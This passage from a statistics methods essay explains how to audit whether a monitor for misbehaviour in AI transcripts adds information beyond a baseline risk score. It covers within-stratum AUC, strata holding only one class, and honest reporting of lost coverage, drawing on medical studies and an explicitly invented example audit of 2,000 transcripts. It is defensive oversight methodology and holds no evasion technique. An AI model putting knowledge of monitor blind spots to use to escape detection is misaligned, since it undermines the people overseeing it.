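| Build counterexamples | The missing class is possible but too rare to find | Constructed cases may not resemble deployed ones |
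| Match positives with negatives | Both classes exist but testing every case is expensive | Added value looks too large without a correction |
| Sample one prompt repeatedly | The baseline depends on the prompt | Only prompts with both outcomes count |
| Weaken the baseline | The operator would really use the weaker baseline | The monitor gets credit for information the stronger baseline had |
| Model incremental value | The question concerns all cases | Small gains, and extrapolation in one-class strata |

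The auditor should first find out why a stratum is empty or has only one class. If the baseline model is overfitted, out-of-fold predictions are enough to fix the problem. If a labelling rule excludes one class from the stratum, the auditor should remove that stratum from the within-stratum analysis, because more data cannot create the missing comparisons. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the equivalent medical example that nobody can estimate the effect of a hysterectomy on people born without a uterus.

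If a stratum could contain both classes, the choice of method depends on how rare the missing class is. Merging is enough when a neighbouring stratum has nearly the same risk and the baseline's AUC within the merged stratum stays close to 0.5. Otherwise, the auditor should estimate m/p and label more cases if the budget allows. If it doesn't, repeated sampling is better for baselines that depend on the prompt, because the outputs come from the system itself. Constructed counterexamples are the fallback for baselines such as length. An operator deciding whether to buy the monitor for all traffic also needs the incremental-value model, even if every stratum contains both classes.

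## How to report the coverage that was lost

Some strata may stay one-class whichever remedy the auditor tries. Readers then need to know which cases the results leave out, and medical researchers, who have had the same problem for much longer, often don't say. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of treatments in intensive care. Fifty-four (68%) did not mention positivity, and five mentioned it without checking it. The other 20 reported a check, although 11 never named the assumption. By comparison, only 25 of the 79 studies failed to mention the assumption that the researchers had adjusted for all confounding.

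Researchers also say little about the patients excluded from an analysis. *Propensity score matching in otolaryngologic literature* covers 92 ear, nose and throat studies that paired treated patients with similar untreated ones. Fifty-nine of them gave no summary statistics for the patients before and after matching, so readers could not compare the matched patients with the original group.

Reporting guidelines only partly address this problem. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (TARGET; Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) provides a 21-item checklist for studies that use patient records to imitate a randomised trial. Its glossary mentions positivity as an example of an assumption, but none of the 21 items names it. Several items are still useful models for an audit, including the ones that require authors to state their assumptions, to give the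 number of people excluded and why, preferably in a flow diagram, and to report how the results change under other choices. For the invented transcripts, the flow diagram would start with 2,000 cases, remove 1,000 because their stratum has no positives and 150 because theirs has no negatives, and end with 850.

### What to report

| Item | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Positives and negatives in every stratum, including unused ones | The counts expose thin strata such as E and let the reader recalculate coverage or apply other weights |
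| The exclusion rule, and when the auditor fixed it | A rule chosen after seeing the scores can favour the monitor |
| Coverage of cases, positives, negatives and pairs | In the running example it ranges from 3.1% of pairs to 65% of positives |
| The weighting | It moves the example's average between 0.657 and 0.693 |
| The presumed cause of each one-class stratum | More data can help if the missing class is rare, but not if a labelling rule excludes it |
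| A description of the excluded cases | An operator can judge how much they matter in deployment |
| Results under other stratum boundaries | The average and its coverage may both depend on where the auditor drew the lines |
| "Not estimable" where there is no AUC | A blank looks like an oversight, and 0.5 looks like a finding |

A reader can rarely tell when researchers chose an exclusion rule. According to *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials*, the researchers had registered only 20 of 200 such studies in advance. An auditor can settle the question with a dated plan, especially if the rule depends only on counts. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, use a rule of this kind, which flags a group when the share receiving a treatment is below

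5 / (√n × ln n)

where n is the sample size. For 2,000 transcripts the limit is 1.5%. It would flag A, where 0% are positive, and F, where 0% are negative. It would not flag E, where 5% are negative, even though that is only five cases, so the auditor still needs a minimum count.

Chatton and colleagues also include a table that gives each flagged group a plain description, its size and the share with the scarce characteristic. One group was 57 students who had experienced violence in childhood and whose parents had relatively little education. Only 2% of them were highly religious, just under the limit of 2.1% for that analysis. The researchers then use their knowledge of the subject to judge the cause. Students can be highly religious whatever their parents' education, so the shortage is probably due to chance.

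The cause matters because auditors usually want to generalize to transcripts outside the test set. Zivich and colleagues point out that the distinction between an impossible class and one missing by chance disappears when the sample is the whole population of interest. An auditor who makes a claim only about these 2,000 transcripts could leave the cause out, but few operators would find such a claim useful.

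### Naming the population

Researchers who restrict their sample to patients with overlap should say which patients the estimate describes. In *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, Lu and Basu (2024) ask which people a study cannot reliably cover, what share of the target population they make up, and how much bias excluding them could cause. They divide the population into people who are well represented, people who are underrepresented, and people who have no comparison because of the study's rules.

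The transcripts can be divided the same way. Strata B to D are reasonably well represented, with 750 cases (37.5%). E has another 100 (5%) but very few negatives. A and F hold the remaining 57.5%. They would belong in Lu and Basu's last group only if a labelling rule excluded the missing class, which is another reason to report the presumed cause.

In their tutorial on propensity score weights, Liu and colleagues suggest the effective sample size as one guide to how much data to exclude, while acknowledging that there is no agreed criterion. It is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

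effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of case i. An auditor should calculate it separately for positives and negatives. With Mantel–Haenszel weights, the 280 positives in B to E are worth 166 and the 570 negatives are worth 236. With weighting by positives, all 280 positives count fully, but the negatives are worth only 38, because each of the five in E has to stand in for 19 positives. For an uninformative monitor, the variance of the average is close to

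(1/12) × (1 / effective positives + 1 / effective negatives)

This gives standard deviations of 0.029 and 0.050, the same as in the earlier calculations. Reporting only "850 transcripts" would hide the difference.

### What recent papers disclose

Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, tested whether AI models can predict a patient's sex, age group and self-reported race from microscope images of tissue. They used 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients and studied 25 organs. A model might predict age only because some diseases are more common in older people, so they grouped cases with similar diagnoses into clusters and calculated the AUROC within each one. The clusters work like strata, and the demographic attribute is the label. For example, if all the patients in a cluster had the same sex, the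 researchers dropped that cluster from the analysis of sex. They weighted the remaining clusters by number of cases.

The mean AUROC across organs was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. Comparing cases within clusters lowered these figures by 0.010, 0.022 and 0.012, so differences in diagnosis seemed to explain little of the models' performance.

The paper gives the exclusion rule, the formula for the weights, and the number of clusters and the results for each organ, and it describes the within-cluster analysis as post hoc. It also reports a repeat of the analysis with a second choice of cluster numbers, which hardly changed the results. Coverage was complete for breast tissue because every breast cluster contained at least two classes in each of the ten splits into training and test cases, so all 8,747 test cases counted in the analysis of age.

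The paper does not report how many clusters or cases the rule removed for the other 24 organs. The loss was probably small for some. For example, small-bowel cases fell into 100 clusters averaging about 57 test cases each, and 55% of the patients were women, so a cluster of average size would almost never contain only one sex by chance.

Lymph nodes are a more worrying case. Their clusters were much more strongly associated with sex than those of any other organ. Breast cancer often spreads to lymph nodes, and only 1% of the study's breast patients were men. If one of the ten lymph-node clusters consisted of breast cancer cases and was of average size, it would have about 308 test cases, perhaps three of them men. An uninformative model's AUROC in that cluster would have a standard deviation of 0.17, yet the cluster would get a tenth of the weight. If a test set contained no men from the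 cluster, the cluster would drop out. The paper does not give the number of men and women in each cluster, so readers can't tell whether anything like this happened. A companion website shows the clusters' demographic make-up, which readers could at least use to identify the ones at risk.

Coverage can also shrink inside a cluster that stays in the analysis. If a cluster lacked one of the six age groups, its AUROC was an average over the others. Chen and colleagues dealt with a similar mismatch when they compared two ways of training a model to predict age from prostate tissue. One method had dropped more of the rare age groups than the other, and the original AUROCs were 0.714 and 0.650. On the same four age groups and the same test cases, the AUROCs were 0.714 and 0.700, so most of the apparent gap had come from the choice of age groups.

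Other medical papers disclose different parts of the problem. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a machine-learning study of fatty liver disease, identifies statin use as the variable that nearly violates positivity and describes a separate analysis to deal with it. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports overlap checks for all patients and for groups chosen to improve overlap, and states that overlap problems largely remained in both after five years of follow-up.

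Some AI papers report lost coverage more completely. Zhou and colleagues counted the one-class questions in their study of token certainty and repeated a key comparison without them. Bulut reported the share of problems, attempts, failures and pairs used in the within-problem result.

### A model report

The table and paragraph below report the invented audit in full. The transcript lengths and the audit plan are also invented. "Chance range" is the range that would contain an uninformative monitor's AUC in about 95% of samples.

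| Stratum | Positives | Negatives | AUC | Chance range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lowest risk) | 0 | 1,000 | Not estimable | – | 0% |
| B | 20 | 380 | 0.70 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 20% |
| C | 60 | 140 | 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 43% |
| D | 105 | 45 | 0.62 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 32% |
| E | 95 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 5% |
| F (highest risk) | 150 | 0 | Not estimable | – | 0% |
| B to E | 280 | 570 | 0.657 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 100% |

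> The monitor's average AUC within strata of baseline risk was 0.657 (Mantel–Haenszel weights). An uninformative monitor would usually score between 0.44 and 0.56. The average covers strata B to E, which contain 850 of the 2,000 transcripts, 280 of the 430 positives and 570 of the 1,570 negatives. It uses 3.1% of all positive–negative pairs, because it compares only transcripts in the same stratum. AUC can't be estimated in A, which has no positives, or in F, which has no negatives. The labelling rules allow both classes in every stratum, so the missing cases are presumably rare. The median transcript has 300 words in A, 1,800 in B to E and 6,000 in F. The audit plan, fixed before scoring, excluded only one-class strata. The strata can't be made finer because the baseline has only six scores. The average is 0.650 without E, and 0.693 if strata are weighted by their number of positives.

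The report gives no results for coarser strata because the baseline could also rank cases within them. For example, if the auditor merged C and D, the baseline alone would have an AUC of 0.70 in the merged stratum. If a baseline gives many distinct scores, the auditor could repeat the analysis with half as many strata and again with twice as many, each time reporting the coverage and the baseline's within-stratum AUC.

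The same audit could also produce this sentence:

> The monitor adds information at every level of baseline risk (average within-stratum AUC 0.66, n = 2,000).

The average is correct, but "every level" includes A and F, where the audit has no evidence either way. Stating the sample size makes this worse, because readers may assume that all 2,000 transcripts contributed. An operator could reasonably conclude that the monitor will catch misbehaviour that the baseline rates as very unlikely, although the test set contained no such case.

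Even "at every level tested" would be too strong. The AUCs in D and E are each about 2.3 standard deviations above 0.5. That would be fairly convincing for a single test, but the usual correction for testing four strata requires about 2.5. Only B and C meet that threshold. The data do support the claim that the monitor adds information on average over B to E.

### Reporting a null result

Suppose another monitor has an average AUC of 0.51 on the same transcripts, with the same weights and a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.57. An auditor might write only that the monitor is redundant. An operator who believed this would switch the monitor off everywhere, including in A, where the audit never tested it.

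"Redundant where tested" corrects the population but still claims too much. The audit could have missed a weak signal, or a useful one confined to a few cases, as in Bulut's study. A better version states what the auditor looked for and where:

> Strata B to E hold 850 of the 2,000 transcripts and 280 of the 430 positives. The monitor's average AUC in these strata was 0.51 (Mantel–Haenszel weights; approximate 95% interval, 0.45 to 0.57). The audit found no sign that the monitor adds to the baseline there, but it could reliably detect only an average AUC of about 0.58 or higher. AUC cannot be estimated in strata A or F, so the audit did not test whether the monitor finds positives that the baseline puts in its lowest-risk stratum.

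"Redundant where tested" is acceptable shorthand if the detection limit appears beside it. Calling a monitor simply "redundant" would need another argument, such as a proof that its score is a function of the baseline's.

### How short the statement can be

All this detail could obscure the result. A reader who wants to know whether the monitor works may skip a long paragraph of qualifications, and auditors may not want to write one. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) lists the extra work for researchers among the common barriers to using reporting guidelines.

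Most of the extra work can be automated, because the program that calculates the average already has the counts. *Causal clarity in statistical software* recommends that software for estimating treatment effects print the necessary assumptions directly below the estimates, in terms of the user's own variables. A program for auditing monitors could likewise print the number of cases, positives and negatives behind each average and list the strata it skipped, so that an auditor would have to delete this information to leave it out. Someone would still have to read the labelling rules to supply the presumed cause of a one-class stratum.

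The full table can go in an appendix as long as the main text still says what the number covers. The shortest acceptable statement for the running example is about 40 words:

> The monitor's average AUC within strata of baseline risk was 0.66 (Mantel–Haenszel weights), based on 850 of the 2,000 cases and 280 of the 430 positives. It could not be estimated for the other 1,150 cases, including the 1,000 with the lowest predicted risk, none of which was positive.

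Subtracting the numerators and denominators of the two fractions also gives the coverage of negatives, 570 of 1,570. The weighting needs to be stated because a different weighting would change the number. The last clause is needed because operators are most likely to assume that the result applies to the lowest-risk cases.
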